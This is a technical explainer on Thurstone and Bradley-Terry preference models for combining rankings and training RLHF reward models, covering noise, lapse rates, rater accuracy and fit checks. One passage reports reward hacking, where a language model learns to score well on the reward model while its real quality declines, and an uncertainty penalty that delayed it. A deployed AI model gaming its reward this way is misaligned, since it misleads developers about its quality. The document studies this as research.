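where d is the chosen response's score minus the other's. This is the negative log-likelihood of the answer under Gumbel noise, so minimising the total loss is maximum likelihood.

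Developers have broken rankings of several responses into pairs. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI asked people in 2022 to rank between four and nine responses to each prompt, and used every pair, so a ranking of nine responses gave 36 pairs. When the researchers shuffled pairs from all the prompts together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data, because each response appeared in many correlated pairs. They therefore processed all the pairs from a prompt together and averaged their losses.

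Using every pair is consistent under both Gumbel and Gaussian noise, by the rank-breaking results described earlier. Averaging the losses also stops long rankings from dominating, since the 36 correlated pairs from a ranking of nine count no more in total than the six from a ranking of four. But it overcorrects, because the ranking of nine contains more information. The full Plackett-Luce likelihood would weight the rankings correctly with little extra computation, because each response needs only one score however many pairs it appears in.

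### Probit loss and careless answers

Replacing the Bradley-Terry (logistic) loss with a probit loss, −ln Φ(d), changes little for pairs with similar scores but matters much more when an answer strongly contradicts the scores. Training changes the scores in proportion to the *gradient*, the rate at which the loss falls as d rises. The gradient is 1/(1 + e^d) for the Bradley-Terry loss and φ(d)/Φ(d) for the probit loss. The probit gradient is a special case of the formula in Chu and Ghahramani. The table gives both gradients, and its last column adds a correction for careless answers. The noise on the difference has a standard deviation of 1 for the probit loss and about 1.81 for the logistic loss.

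| d | Logistic | Probit | Probit with 2% lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.055 | 0.055 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.798 | 0.782 |
| −2 | 0.881 | 2.373 | 1.638 |
| −4 | 0.982 | 4.226 | 0.013 |
| −8 | 1.000 | 8.121 | 0.000 |

Suppose an annotator clicks the wrong button on a pair where the better response leads by 4. The gradient is 0.98 under the logistic loss and 4.2 under the probit loss, so the mislabelled pair has about four times as much effect on the scores under probit. The probit gradient is larger because the normal curve has thinner tails, giving this answer a probability of about 0.003%, compared with 1.8% under the logistic curve. The logistic gradient never exceeds 1, however large the gap.

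Part of the fourfold difference comes from the units, because a gap of 4 is more extreme on the probit scale. If we rescale the probit curve to match the logistic curve's slope at zero, the probit gradient falls to 1.8, which is still nearly twice the logistic gradient.

A single careless answer can distort a fitted model, and in this example it distorts the Gaussian model more than the logistic one. Suppose utility depends on one feature, and people compare 100 pairs of responses that differ by one unit of it. They choose the response with more of the feature 76 times. One further pair differs by eight units, and a careless annotator chooses the wrong response. Without that answer, both models predict that people will choose the better response in a one-unit pair 76% of the time. Including it lowers the prediction to 68% with the logistic loss and 62% with the probit loss, which assumes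 Gaussian noise.

A *lapse rate* repairs this by allowing for answers that have nothing to do with the utilities. If a person answers at random with probability e, the probability of the observed choice becomes

(1 − e) · Φ(d) + e/2

With a lapse rate of 2%, every answer has a probability of at least 1%. If the better response leads by 4 and the worse one is chosen, a random click is about 320 times as likely to be the cause as Gaussian noise, so the answer contributes almost nothing to the gradient. Less surprising answers keep most of their influence. In the example with 101 answers, the prediction stays at 76%.

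The same correction works for the logistic loss. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* assumes a 10% chance that a person answers at random, because people still make some mistakes even when one option is far better. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) instead gives each rater their own probability that a comparison follows the Bradley-Terry model, which suits data where a few raters are much less careful than the rest.

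Researchers can estimate the lapse rate by including pairs with an obvious answer. If people get 1% of these wrong, the lapse rate is about 2%, since half of random answers are right by chance. If the rate is set too high, genuine but unexpected answers have too little effect on the fit. With a lapse rate, the likelihood may also have more than one peak. Early in training, when many scores are still wrong, a correct answer that strongly contradicts them would have almost no effect. Training first with the plain logistic loss and adding the lapse rate later reduces this risk.

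### Predicting a distribution for each response

A standard reward model gives each response one score, whether people agree about it or are divided. It can represent disagreement only by moving the scores of two responses closer together. Several models from 2025 and 2026 instead predict a distribution of scores for each response.

The spread of such a distribution can reflect both noise in people's judgements and the model's uncertainty after seeing limited data. The formula in Chu and Ghahramani separates these as 2σ² and V, respectively. *RewardUQ* (2026) addresses the model's uncertainty by adding upper and lower bounds to each score, while keeping the Bradley-Terry model of judgement. These bounds should be far apart for responses unlike those in the training data.

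Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, try to capture both with one distribution. Their model treats the reward for each response as normally distributed and predicts its mean and standard deviation. It averages the Bradley-Terry probability over the possible rewards of the two responses. This average has no simple formula, so they estimate it by drawing random reward values.

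On RewardBench, a public test of whether reward models pick the better of two responses, their model was right 84.2% of the time, compared with 82.9% for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. Averaging five Bradley-Terry models gave 84.8% but took five times the compute. The improvement in accuracy is small, but the results on uncertainty are stronger. When the researchers reversed some of the training labels, the model's uncertainty rose until half were reversed and then fell, as it should. Its uncertainty was also higher for legal, mathematical and foreign-language text than for ordinary chat.

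Uncertainty is measured by the average overlap between a response's distribution and those of other responses, rather than by its standard deviation, because the importance of a standard deviation depends on how far apart the means are. Doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves the overlap unchanged, which is convenient because the unit of utility is arbitrary. But two responses with the same mean and the same small standard deviation overlap completely. The measure can therefore be high simply because a response's utility is average, and low because it is exceptional.

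Subtracting this uncertainty from the reward during training delayed *reward hacking*, in which a language model learns to score well on the reward model while its real quality declines. Quality peaked at around 600 training steps with the Bradley-Terry model, but kept improving for longer and reached a higher maximum with the uncertainty penalty.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* replaces the normal distribution with a separate probability for each point on a rating scale. It assumes that the ratings of two responses are independent. The probability of preferring one response is the probability that its rating is higher. The distribution can have two peaks, so it can represent a response that some people love and others dislike.

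The paper reports accuracy 2.9 to 7.4 percentage points above earlier reward models. The best version averaged 74.2% over four benchmarks, compared with 68.6% for a Bradley-Terry model of similar size. The two started from different language models, so the distribution may not explain the gap. On PPE-P, one of the four benchmarks, the Bradley-Terry model scored higher, at 68.3% compared with 63.9%.

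The predicted spread also needs careful interpretation, because the formula doesn't count equal ratings towards either response's probability of being preferred. Training therefore pushes the chosen response's predicted ratings towards the top of the scale and the other's towards the bottom. If two responses had the same even spread over ten ratings, each would be preferred with probability 45%, and the remaining 10% would be the probability of a tie, which the data don't contain.

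### Small gaps and large noise

If 60% of people prefer one response to another, the utilities may be close or the noise may be large. The gap in utility is 0.36 if the noise on each response has a standard deviation of 1, and 1.07 if it has a standard deviation of 3. Comparing the same responses with many others would help show which have unusually large noise, but most responses in a reward-model dataset appear in very few comparisons, so the model has to infer their noise from responses with similar features.

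Fang and colleagues studied this problem in a reward model based on Thurstone's Case III that predicts a mean and variance for each response. As in any Thurstone model, paired comparisons can't determine the overall scale. The predicted means and standard deviations were strongly correlated, which suggests that the model had not separated quality from disagreement. The model was about as accurate as a Bradley-Terry model.

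Sun and colleagues use logistic noise of a fixed size, which sets the scale in principle but does little to set it in practice. A gap of 1 in mean reward with no extra Gaussian noise gives a preference of 73%, and so does a gap of 2 if the difference in reward has a standard deviation of 2.76. Their model also tends to raise the variance for pairs it predicts wrongly and lower it for pairs it predicts correctly, so some of the variance may reflect its own errors rather than people's disagreement.

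*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves a similar result for inattentive judges. It models the log-odds of a choice as the difference in reward multiplied by the judge's attention, plus a default tendency to pick one side. Log-odds of 1, a 73% preference, could come from a reward gap of 1 with full attention, a gap of 4 with a quarter of the attention, or no gap and a default of 1. If attention and defaults are free to vary, every set of rewards can fit the comparisons perfectly, so a larger model or more data of the same kind can't identify the true rewards.

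Fang and colleagues add two labels for each response, which record whether its noisy utility exceeds a low threshold and a high one. This is much like rating the response as bad, normal or good. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. If a response exceeds 0 with probability 84% and 1 with probability 50%, its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is 1. If the probabilities are 69% and 50%, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2. Two thresholds are enough to find both the mean and the standard deviation because they give two equations.

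These labels raised the RewardBench accuracy of a model trained on the MultiPref dataset from 73.2% to between 78.4% and 82.1%, depending on their source. Bradley-Terry reached 71.7% on the same data, or 75.9% when trained on majority votes. On PPE-P, however, Bradley-Terry scored 59.3% after training on MultiPref, while the version with the best RewardBench result scored 56.3%.

The labels came from another reward model or from AI judges, not from people. They add outside information about quality that Fang and colleagues did not give to a Bradley-Terry model, so the results don't show how much of the gain comes from modelling the variance. The learned variance may also describe how much the judges' scores vary between similar responses rather than how much people disagree. Asking several people to rate each response as bad, normal or good would measure disagreement more directly.

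*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* also tried adding labels of good, normal and bad. This changed average accuracy by less than one percentage point in either direction across four model sizes.

The scale matters once a developer uses the variance in training. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives a cautious reward for Gaussian uncertainty about the true reward. It is the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, where β is the strength of the penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting point. If β is 1, a response with mean 1 and variance 0.2 has a cautious reward of 0.9, and a response with mean 1.5 and variance 1 has a higher one of 1.0. Doubling the means and standard deviations would fit the comparisons equally well in a Case III model, but it changes the cautious rewards to 1.6 and 1.0, so the first response now has the higher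 one.

Fang and colleagues subtract a multiple of the standard deviation instead, so the order of the responses doesn't depend on the unit of utility. In their tests, choosing the best of several responses by this lower estimate worked better than choosing by the mean, as judged by a separate reward model. Either penalty also counts against responses that people disagree about, if the variance includes disagreement. A developer who wants to penalize only the reward model's uncertainty about a response's utility needs an estimate of V that excludes the noise in people's judgements.

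## Combining rankings from people who differ

People's rankings differ partly because some people judge carelessly and partly because people want different things. When a researcher combines the rankings, careless answers deserve less weight, but answers that merely reflect unusual tastes do not.

### One split, several explanations

If 60% of answers favour A over B, Case V gives a utility gap of 0.36 standard deviations of one option's noise. At least three very different populations would produce this same gap.

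| Population | Answers favouring A | Chance that a person repeats their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks A 60% of the time | 60% | 52% |
| 60% of people always pick A, 40% always pick B | 60% | 100% |
| 20% of people always pick A, the rest toss a coin | 60% | 60% |

Answers pooled across people, as in Thurstone's Case II, cannot distinguish between three kinds of population: one where everyone mildly prefers A to B, one where two camps disagree completely, and one where a few careful people are mixed with many careless ones.

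Repeated questions can distinguish carelessness from a difference in taste, as the last column shows. Answers about many different options can too, if the researcher records who gave them. A careless person disagrees with the others at random, while a person with a different taste keeps disagreeing with them about the same options.

### People who judge with unequal care

Jin and colleagues assume that everyone shares one set of utilities but that each person has their own *accuracy*, γ, which divides the noise. With Gaussian noise, the probability that a given person prefers option 1 to option 2 is

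P(1 beats 2) = Φ( γ(u₁ − u₂) / √2 )

In the running example, a person with accuracy 1 prefers A to B 64% of the time. With accuracy 2 this rises to 76%, and with accuracy 0.25 it falls to 54%. When two options are close, the information in an answer grows with the square of the accuracy, so one answer from a person with accuracy 2 gives as much information as 64 answers from a person with accuracy 0.25.

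Nobody knows the accuracies in advance, so the algorithm estimates them together with the utilities:

1. Set every accuracy to 1.
2. Hold the accuracies fixed and move the utilities a small step in the direction that raises the likelihood. Then shift them so that they sum to zero.
3. Hold the utilities fixed and move the accuracies a small step in the same way.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the values settle.

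Each step is a concave problem, but the joint problem is not, and the proof that the algorithm converges requires a starting point near the true values. The unit is arbitrary here too, so anyone who needs the utilities themselves, not only their order, should also fix the unit, for instance by making the accuracies average 1.

Jin and colleagues simulated nine people who compared twenty items. They measured success by Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. The table shows average results when each person answered about 230 questions.

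| Accuracies | One accuracy for everyone | Separate accuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Three people at 10, six at 0.25 | 0.850 | 0.961 |
| The same, but a third of them reverse their preferences | 0.552 | 0.960 |
| All nine at 2.5 | 0.927 | 0.925 |

Estimating a separate accuracy for each person makes the results barely worse when people are equally careful. It helps most when some people rank backwards, out of malice or because they misread which end of the list was the top. The model gives such a person a negative accuracy, which turns their answers into useful evidence. A person who answers at random gets an accuracy near zero and has almost no influence.

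Flipping the sign of every accuracy and every utility leaves the likelihood unchanged, so the method has to assume that most people are honest. The method can still fail when data are scarce. With about 76 answers per person, accuracies of 2.5 and 0.25, and a third of the people answering backwards, tau averaged 0.636 with a standard deviation of 0.282 between trials. This wide spread suggests that some fits reversed the whole ranking.

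The gains on real data were much smaller. In one dataset, 624 online workers made 12,728 comparisons of the reading difficulty of 490 texts, and estimating a separate accuracy for each worker raised the best tau from 0.345 to 0.373. In the other, 199 workers compared the populations of fifteen countries, and tau rose from 0.752 to 0.771, which amounts to one more of the 105 pairs of countries in the right order. A rival method, which gives each worker a fixed chance of reporting the opposite of the model's prediction, did equally well on the country data. Jin and colleagues point out that this method does not extend easily to rankings of more than two options.

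### Weighting whole rankings

Yi, Li and Liu (2016), in *Bayesian Aggregation of Rank Data with Covariates and Heterogeneous Rankers*, apply the same idea to rankings. Each ranker has a weight of 0.5, 1 or 2, with equal prior probability, and the variance of the ranker's noise is one divided by that weight. An option's utility is a linear function of its features plus a deviation specific to that option, so options with similar features start with similar utilities. The Gibbs sampler described earlier needs one extra step, which redraws each ranker's weight based on how far that ranker's noisy utilities are from the shared ones.

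One test of the model used thirteen experts' rankings of 24 American football quarterbacks in one week of the 2014 season. The model gave seven experts clearly higher reliability weights than the other six. Over the whole season, those seven scored 0.589 on a measure of prediction accuracy and the others 0.550, so the weights did identify better judges. But the weights hardly affected the combined ranking, because the experts mostly agreed. Compared with equal weights, the model's weights only swapped two pairs of neighbours, between sixteenth and nineteenth place.

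Weighting rankers by their estimated accuracy can do harm when their tastes differ. Yi and colleagues simulated 69 equally careful rankers in three camps with different utilities, containing about 50%, 30% and 20% of them. The weighted model fits a single set of utilities to everyone, so it gave the two smaller camps lower weights and strengthened the largest camp's opinion. A ranker's low estimated accuracy may therefore reflect different tastes rather than carelessness.

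### Paying people to rank honestly

Preventing careless answers may be better than correcting for them. Rewarding accuracy directly is impossible when nobody knows the right order. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* proposes paying people based on how well their rankings agree with other people's. For every other ranker, a person gains a point for each pair of options the two put in the same order and loses a point for each pair they order differently.

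The proof covers Thurstone's model with a different noise level for each person. If a ranker's impression puts one option above another, that impression is evidence about the true order, so another honest person is more likely than not to agree. Swapping two neighbouring options into the order the ranker perceives therefore improves the payment. If everyone else is honest, an honest ranking is at least as likely as a dishonest one to earn at least any given amount. Honesty is therefore in the interest of people who dislike risk as well as those who only care about their average payment.

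In simulations with 25 people and 30 items, honest rankers' payments were distributed as the theory predicts. In real data on sushi preferences, people's rankings usually earned more than random ones, but not at every payment level. The average payment fell steadily as a person's ranking was scrambled further.

The scheme works only if people have no easier basis for agreement, such as ranking papers by the fame of the authors' universities, and are judging the same underlying values. Suppose 60% of people always prefer A to B and 40% always prefer B. Someone in the minority who knows this can expect to lose 0.2 points per other person by answering honestly and to gain 0.2 by pretending to prefer A. The scheme suits tasks in which people differ in how carefully they judge, but it would discourage minorities from reporting their tastes.

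### Mixtures of groups

A *mixture model* divides people into groups, each with its own utilities. The researcher does not know who belongs to which group, so the likelihood of one person's answers is an average over the groups:

L = p₁ · P(answers | utilities of group 1) + p₂ · P(answers | utilities of group 2) + …

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the groups' shares of the population. All of a person's answers go into each term together. Averaging over groups separately for every answer would discard the fact that the same person gave them.

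The split population from the discussion of variances shows how a mixture model can use a person's earlier answers to predict later ones. Half the judges value B at 3 and half at −2, while everyone values A at 1 and C at 0. A pooled model gives everyone a 53% chance of preferring B to C. But someone who has already picked B over A has a 98% chance of belonging to the half that likes B, so a mixture model gives them a 97% chance of preferring B to C.

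The number of groups is usually unknown. Yi and colleagues use a *Dirichlet process* prior, which allows any number of groups but favours placing people in existing groups over creating new ones. With their three simulated groups, the model correctly identified whether two people belonged to the same group in 98 to 99% of cases, depending on the prior. It tended to add a few small groups, for an average total of 3.6 to 5.7. When everyone shared one opinion, the average was 1.0 to 1.2.

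Real opinions may not fall into neat groups. Yi and colleagues also analysed how 69 orthodontists ranked the treatment results of 108 patients. The patients were split into nine separate sets of twelve, so only features such as measured distances between teeth connected the sets. The mixture model divided the experts into 24 groups. The largest had 19, 9 and 6 members, and half the experts were in groups of fewer than five. The weighted model classed most of the experts in small groups as unreliable.

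Yi and colleagues conclude that half the experts hold three distinct opinions and that the others are mostly inconsistent. They acknowledge that the others may instead have relied on information missing from the recorded features. The choice between the weighted and mixture models made little difference to the overall result, since their rankings disagreed on about 5% of pairs. It would matter much more to someone deciding which experts to consult again.

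### A consensus plus personal tastes

At the other extreme, the researcher can estimate separate utilities for each person. This needs no assumption about groups, but it takes a lot of data. If about ten comparisons per item give a standard error of 0.8 for a whole group, each person would have to make that many comparisons to reach the same modest precision.

*Shared latent factors* are a compromise. Simpson and Gurevych (2019), in *Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning for Crowds*, write the utility of option a for person j as

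u(a, j) = t(a) + v₁(a) · w₁(j) + v₂(a) · w₂(j) + …

Here t is the consensus utility. Each factor v describes one way tastes vary, and the weight w measures how strongly a person shares that taste. For books, one factor might rank science fiction novels, with a positive weight for readers who agree with that ranking and a negative weight for readers who hold the opposite view. The usual probit formula then accounts for random noise in each comparison.

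The split population needs only one factor. The consensus utilities are 1, 0.5 and 0, and the factor is 2.5 for B and zero for the other two. A person with weight 1 values B at 0.5 + 2.5 = 3, and a person with weight −1 values it at −2. Someone with weight 0.2 values it at 1, an intermediate value that a mixture of two groups could not represent. Factors also let people share some tastes and not others. If two listeners both like jazz but disagree about opera, each listener's rankings can inform jazz predictions for the other, whereas a mixture model would have to put them in the same group for both genres or in different groups for both.

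The model uses Gaussian processes to relate the consensus and the factors to the options' features, and each person's weights to that person's features, so it can make predictions for new options and new people. The researcher sets more factors than are likely to be needed, and the prior shrinks the unnecessary ones towards zero. Fitting uses small random batches of comparisons, so the computation per step does not grow with the dataset.

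Simpson and Gurevych object to earlier methods that treat all disagreement as labelling error. Such methods can get even the consensus wrong when few people judge each option. Suppose that, in the split population, eight of the ten people who compare B with A happen to like B. About 74% of the ten people's answers will favour B, so Case V will put B 0.91 above A, even though A narrowly wins in the whole population. A factor model can learn from the ten people's other answers that eight of them share an unusual liking for B, and correct for it.

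They tested the model on preferences for sushi and on judgements of which of two arguments was more convincing. On sushi, where the largest dataset had 5,000 people and 100 kinds, the model performed about as well as earlier, less scalable methods. For the arguments, a typical training set had about 16,400 comparisons of 1,052 arguments by 1,442 people, or about 11 per person. Here the model outperformed the previous best method, which used a single utility function for everyone. Modelling the consensus improved the predictions of personal preferences. Modelling personal preferences also made the predicted consensus more accurate, so separating out taste can be worthwhile even for a researcher who only wants one ranking.

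Comparisons alone cannot determine the consensus, because adding 1 to everyone's weight and subtracting the factor from the consensus leaves every person's utilities unchanged. The prior resolves this by centring the weights on zero, which pulls the consensus towards the average of the people in the sample. If the sample contains too many science fiction readers, the consensus will therefore favour science fiction too much.

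### Pooled utilities as a collective decision

Researchers sometimes use pooled utilities to make choices on behalf of a group. In one study, online workers compared pairs of patients with kidney disease, and the researchers pooled the answers in a Bradley-Terry model to set priorities for a kidney exchange. Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia, in *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, call this pooling a "leap of faith" because the model describes a single person. They ask whether the maximum likelihood estimate is a reasonable voting rule, whatever produced the answers. For Case V, which they call the Thurstone-Mosteller model, the estimate meets two of their four conditions.

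| Condition | Requirement | Case V |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto efficiency | If X beats Y more often than it loses, and does better than Y against every other option, Y is not ranked above X | Meets it |
| Monotonicity | An extra win for X over Y never lowers X, or raises Y, relative to any option | Meets it |
| Pairwise majority consistency | If the majorities in all pairs form a consistent order, the estimate follows it | Fails it |
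| Separability | If two datasets each put X above Y, so does the combined dataset | Fails it |

Pareto efficiency is easy to prove. If the estimate put Y above X despite X's better record, swapping their utilities would raise the likelihood, so the estimate could not have been the maximum. Monotonicity is harder to prove because one extra answer shifts every utility, and the proof relies on the log-concavity discussed in the section on fitting. Monotonicity gives people a reason to take part, since an answer in favour of an option can never count against it. An extra answer can still change the order of two options it did not involve.

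The following data show how the estimate can depart from the majority:

- X beats Y by 3 answers to 2.
- X beats Z by 3 answers to 2.
- Y beats Z by 10 answers to 1.

The majorities give the order X, Y, Z, but the maximum likelihood estimate puts Y first, 0.31 above X, with Z 1.06 below X. Y's ten wins over Z raise its estimated utility above X's, even though X won their direct comparison. If Y had only one win over Z, X would stay first, and the order changes at about four wins.

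If Case V were exactly true, this conflict would disappear with enough data, because the better option in each pair would win more than half the time. A conflict that isn't due to chance is therefore a sign that the model does not fit. Noothigattu and colleagues drew random winning percentages for three options and kept only the cases where the majorities formed a consistent order. The Case V estimate broke that order in 17.8% of these cases, and the Bradley-Terry estimate in 16.6%. Real data are seldom so irregular, so the rate in practice is probably lower.

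The failure of separability is less serious than it seems. Suppose that in one dataset X beats Z by 6 answers to 4, and Z beats Y by 100 to 1. In the other, X again beats Z by 6 to 4, and Y beats X by 100 to 1. The estimate from each dataset alone puts X 0.36 above Z. Together, the datasets give overwhelming evidence that Z is better than Y and Y is better than X, so the combined estimate puts Z far ahead of X. Few would want to overrule 200 answers because of a 12 to 8 majority. Such reversals were also rare, occurring in about 1.5% of random pairs of datasets with three options.

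### Does a lopsided vote show strong feeling?

Noothigattu and colleagues defend the departures from majority rule as a trade-off in which a strong preference on one pair can outweigh a weak majority on another. Many people would accept this principle. If three of five friends slightly prefer one restaurant and the other two can't stand it, perhaps the group should eat somewhere else.

The model estimates how strongly people prefer an option from how consistently they choose it, but the two can differ. Nearly everyone picks the cheaper of two identical pens, though nobody cares much. A question of conscience may divide a group evenly although everyone feels strongly, and the estimated utility gap is then zero. A vote of 10 to 1 for Y over Z may mean that people feel strongly or only that the difference is easy to see.

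Pooled utilities can also miss how strongly some people prefer an option. Suppose everyone values A at 1, while 30% of people value B at 4 and the other 70% value it at 0. B's average utility is 1.2, higher than A's, but A wins 54% of the comparisons, and Case V puts A ahead by 0.13. The 30% who prefer B already choose it 98% of the time, so valuing it even more would barely change their answers. Here the estimated ranking matches the majority's preference rather than the average utilities, but in the example of X, Y and Z it went against the majority, so it does not reliably match either.

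Anyone making a decision for a group can avoid this by separating estimation from voting. Researchers working with a food charity fitted a Thurstone model to each stakeholder's comparisons of possible recipient organisations. They then combined the predicted rankings with the *Borda count*, in which an option earns points for its position in each person's ranking. Noise affects only the estimate of what each person wants, and everyone's ranking counts equally, however consistent their answers are. However, each person has to answer enough questions to fit their own model. A mixture or factor model would reduce the number needed.

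### Offering several options

A system can sometimes offer a group several options instead of choosing one for everyone. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* models a population of user types with their own Gaussian utilities and considers a chatbot that offers k answers and lets the user pick a favourite. It proves that, against any competitor offering a single answer, a suitably trained system can offer at least one answer that the user prefers with probability k/(k + 1). This probability is 1/2 for one answer, 2/3 for two and 4/5 for four, and no system can guarantee a higher one in general.

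If k + 1 answers are drawn independently from the same system, each is equally likely, by symmetry, to be the user's favourite, so the first k contain the favourite with probability k/(k + 1). Training continues until no other source of single answers could beat k of the system's answers more often than another of the system's own answers does.

Training for the highest win rate with a single answer does not have this property. If 60% of users always prefer A and 40% always prefer B, the system learns to give A every time. Ten answers from it would all be A, even though offering both A and B would satisfy everyone.

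The guarantee is weaker evidence of variety when each answer gets its own noise. As with the duplicate beach holidays, at least one of two copies of A then beats an equally good B with probability 2/3, so a system could reach that target by repeating an answer. If the copies share their noise, which is more realistic for identical texts, extra answers help only if they differ. The results are theoretical so far, and they assume that users read all k answers and can recognise the one they like best.

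## Checking the fit and interpreting the utilities

Every fitting method returns utilities, even when the model describes the data badly. Before relying on these utilities, a researcher should compare the model's predictions with the observed pairwise proportions, the frequencies of complete rankings, and rankings left out of the fit.

### Predicted and observed proportions

The simplest check is to convert the fitted utilities back into percentages and compare them with the observed ones. In *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli*, Thurstone asked 250 pupils at a Chicago high school which of two nationalities they would rather associate with, for all 78 pairs of thirteen nationalities. The Case V fit gave Canadians a utility of 0.97 and Spaniards −0.35. From that difference, the model predicts that 82.5% of pupils would prefer Canadians, and 79.9% did. Over all the pairs,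 the predicted and observed percentages differed by an average of 3.6 percentage points.

With 250 answers per pair, chance alone would produce an average difference of about 0.02 even if Case V were exactly right, so some of the misfit is real. Thurstone then fitted Case III, which gives each nationality its own noise, and the average difference fell to 0.025. The Case V errors were largest for Jews, at 0.058, and Case III estimated the widest spread for opinions of Jews. That spread might come from two groups with opposed opinions, which neither case represents.

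Thurstone also described a way to choose between the cases before fitting. The researcher plots the normal deviates from comparing one option with each of the others against the corresponding deviates for a second option. Under Case V the two sets differ only by a constant, so the points lie near a line with a slope of 1, but the slopes in the nationality data were not 1. A noisier option changes the slope because its proportions are closer to 50%, which makes its deviates less spread out.

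Thurstone's final rule was to prefer the case with the smaller average difference. This favours Case III almost automatically, because Case V is a special case of it and the extra parameters can also fit chance variation. With thirteen options, Case III has twelve more parameters, so by the usual likelihood-ratio test the researcher should prefer it only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than about 10.5. That threshold assumes independent answers, so when each person judges many pairs, it is safer to fit both cases to most of the people and see which better predicts the remaining people's answers.

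### New rankings

The log-likelihood of new rankings is a fairer test of the estimated utilities than the log-likelihood of the rankings used to fit them. For the ten rankings used earlier, the log-likelihood was −15.26 under the maximum likelihood estimate and −15.39 under the true utilities. The estimate scored higher only because it was fitted to those ten rankings. On ten new rankings, its log-likelihood would be about 0.13 lower than that of the true utilities on average.

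To test the fit, the researcher should hold out whole rankings, or all the rankings from some people, instead of single pairs. If a ranking places A above B and B above C, those two pairs already imply that A ranks above C, so holding out only A against C doesn't test the model's predictions.

Even a perfect model predicts individual noisy judgements poorly. In the running example, the true utilities give a new ranking an average log-probability of −1.63, compared with −1.79 for treating all six orders as equally likely. This advantage reaches twice its standard error after about 40 held-out rankings. The best possible accuracy on single pairwise answers is 68%, but the same utilities predict the majority preference correctly in every pair, so accuracy figures from the two scoring methods are not comparable.

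### Complete orders

A model can match every pairwise proportion and still predict the wrong rankings. Suppose half of a group ranks three options ABC and the other half ranks them CBA. Every pair then splits 50–50, and Case V fits the proportions exactly with three equal utilities. But it predicts that each of the six possible orders will occur a sixth of the time, when four of them never occur.

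With three options, the researcher can compare the observed and expected counts for each of the six possible orders. For 100 rankings in the running example, the expected counts are 34 for ABC, 21 each for ACB and BAC, 9 each for BCA and CAB, and 6 for CBA. To compute the test statistic, the researcher squares the difference between the two counts for each order, divides it by the expected count, and adds up the results. If Case V is right, the statistic is below about 7.8 in 95% of samples.

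This test doesn't work for long lists, because almost none of the 3.6 million possible orders of ten options will appear in the data. The researcher can instead check how often each option comes first or last, and how often each of the six possible orders occurs within a few chosen sets of three options.

### A fit index that random answers pass

Software often reduces the fit to one number, which can be badly misleading. William Revelle gives an example in the Personality Project's *Thurstone Case V scaling*, the manual page for the R function `thurstone`. The function reports

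1 − (sum of squared residuals) / (sum of squared observed proportions)

Revelle generated 100 random orders of five options and fitted Case V to them. The fit was practically perfect, although the data were meaningless.

The denominator causes the problem, because it makes the index mostly a measure of how far the proportions are from zero. When the orders are random, every proportion is close to 0.5 and its square is about 0.25. Case V also predicts proportions close to 0.5, so the squared residuals average only about 0.0005 and the index should be about 0.998.

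The share of the variation around 0.5 that the model explains is a better measure, but it can still mislead. Case V would explain about 80% of this variation even for random rankings of five options. Each ranking is internally consistent, so an option that happens to do well against one rival tends to do well against the others. With random answers to separate pairwise questions, Case V would explain about 40%. Testing on held-out rankings reveals the problem, because utilities fitted to random rankings predict new random rankings no better than guessing.

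### Stochastic transitivity

Some checks need no fitted utilities at all. If people prefer option 1 to option 2 and option 2 to option 3, each at least half the time, we can ask how often they should prefer option 1 to option 3. This property is *stochastic transitivity*, and it has three common versions:

- Weak: P(1 beats 3) ≥ ½
- Moderate: P(1 beats 3) ≥ min( P(1 beats 2), P(2 beats 3) )
- Strong: P(1 beats 3) ≥ max( P(1 beats 2), P(2 beats 3) )

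If people prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 80% of the time, weak stochastic transitivity requires them to prefer A to C at least 50% of the time, moderate at least 60% and strong at least 80%.

| Model | Version it guarantees |
|---|---|
| Case V | Strong |
| Case III | Moderate |
| Gaussian noise with any correlations | Moderate |
| Mixture of groups | None |

Case V guarantees the strong version because every difference has the same noise, and the gap from option 1 to option 3 is the sum of the two smaller gaps. When the noise varies between pairs, a large gap can come with a lot of noise, so the strong version can fail. But by the triangle inequality, the standard deviation of the difference between options 1 and 3 can't exceed the sum of the other two standard deviations. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon) uses this fact to show that the probability of choosing option 1 over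 option 3 can't fall below the smaller of the other two probabilities.

For example, if C's noise in the running example has a standard deviation of 3, A beats B 64% of the time, B beats C 56% and A beats C 62%. This breaks the strong version, since 62% is less than 64%, but satisfies the moderate one.

Human choices often violate strong stochastic transitivity. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and J. Edward Russo, prison inmates in Michigan tried to pick the larger of two rectangles. One rectangle was slightly larger than two others of equal area. The inmates picked it 85% of the time against the one with a similar shape, but only 67% of the time against the one with a different shape. They split 50–50 between the two equal ones. Given that split, strong stochastic transitivity would require the 67% to be at least 85%.

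He and Natenzon describe a similar result with gambles. Researchers found two gambles, one riskier than the other, that each of 21 students liked about equally. They then added a gamble that was plainly better than the safer one. The students chose it 95% of the time over the safer gamble but only 78% of the time over the riskier one.

In both experiments, people found similar options easier to compare. Correlated noise represents this well, because the noise that two similar options share cancels out of their difference. For the rectangles, the noise on the difference would have to be about 2.4 times as large for the pair with different shapes. Case III could also fit those three percentages by giving the odd-shaped rectangle a large variance, but it would then make the implausible prediction that people struggle to compare that rectangle with others of its own shape.

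Mixing groups with different preferences can violate even the weak version. If a third of people rank the options ABC, a third BCA and a third CAB, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. Each person's preferences are consistent, but no single set of utilities describes the group. A clear violation of the weak version therefore rules out every Thurstone model with one normal distribution per option.

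Sampling error often makes observed proportions violate strong stochastic transitivity even when the model is correct. If three options have equal utilities and people judge each pair separately, the proportions violate it three times out of four. The researcher should measure the size of the violations over many sets of three options and compare it with the size of those in data simulated from the fitted model.

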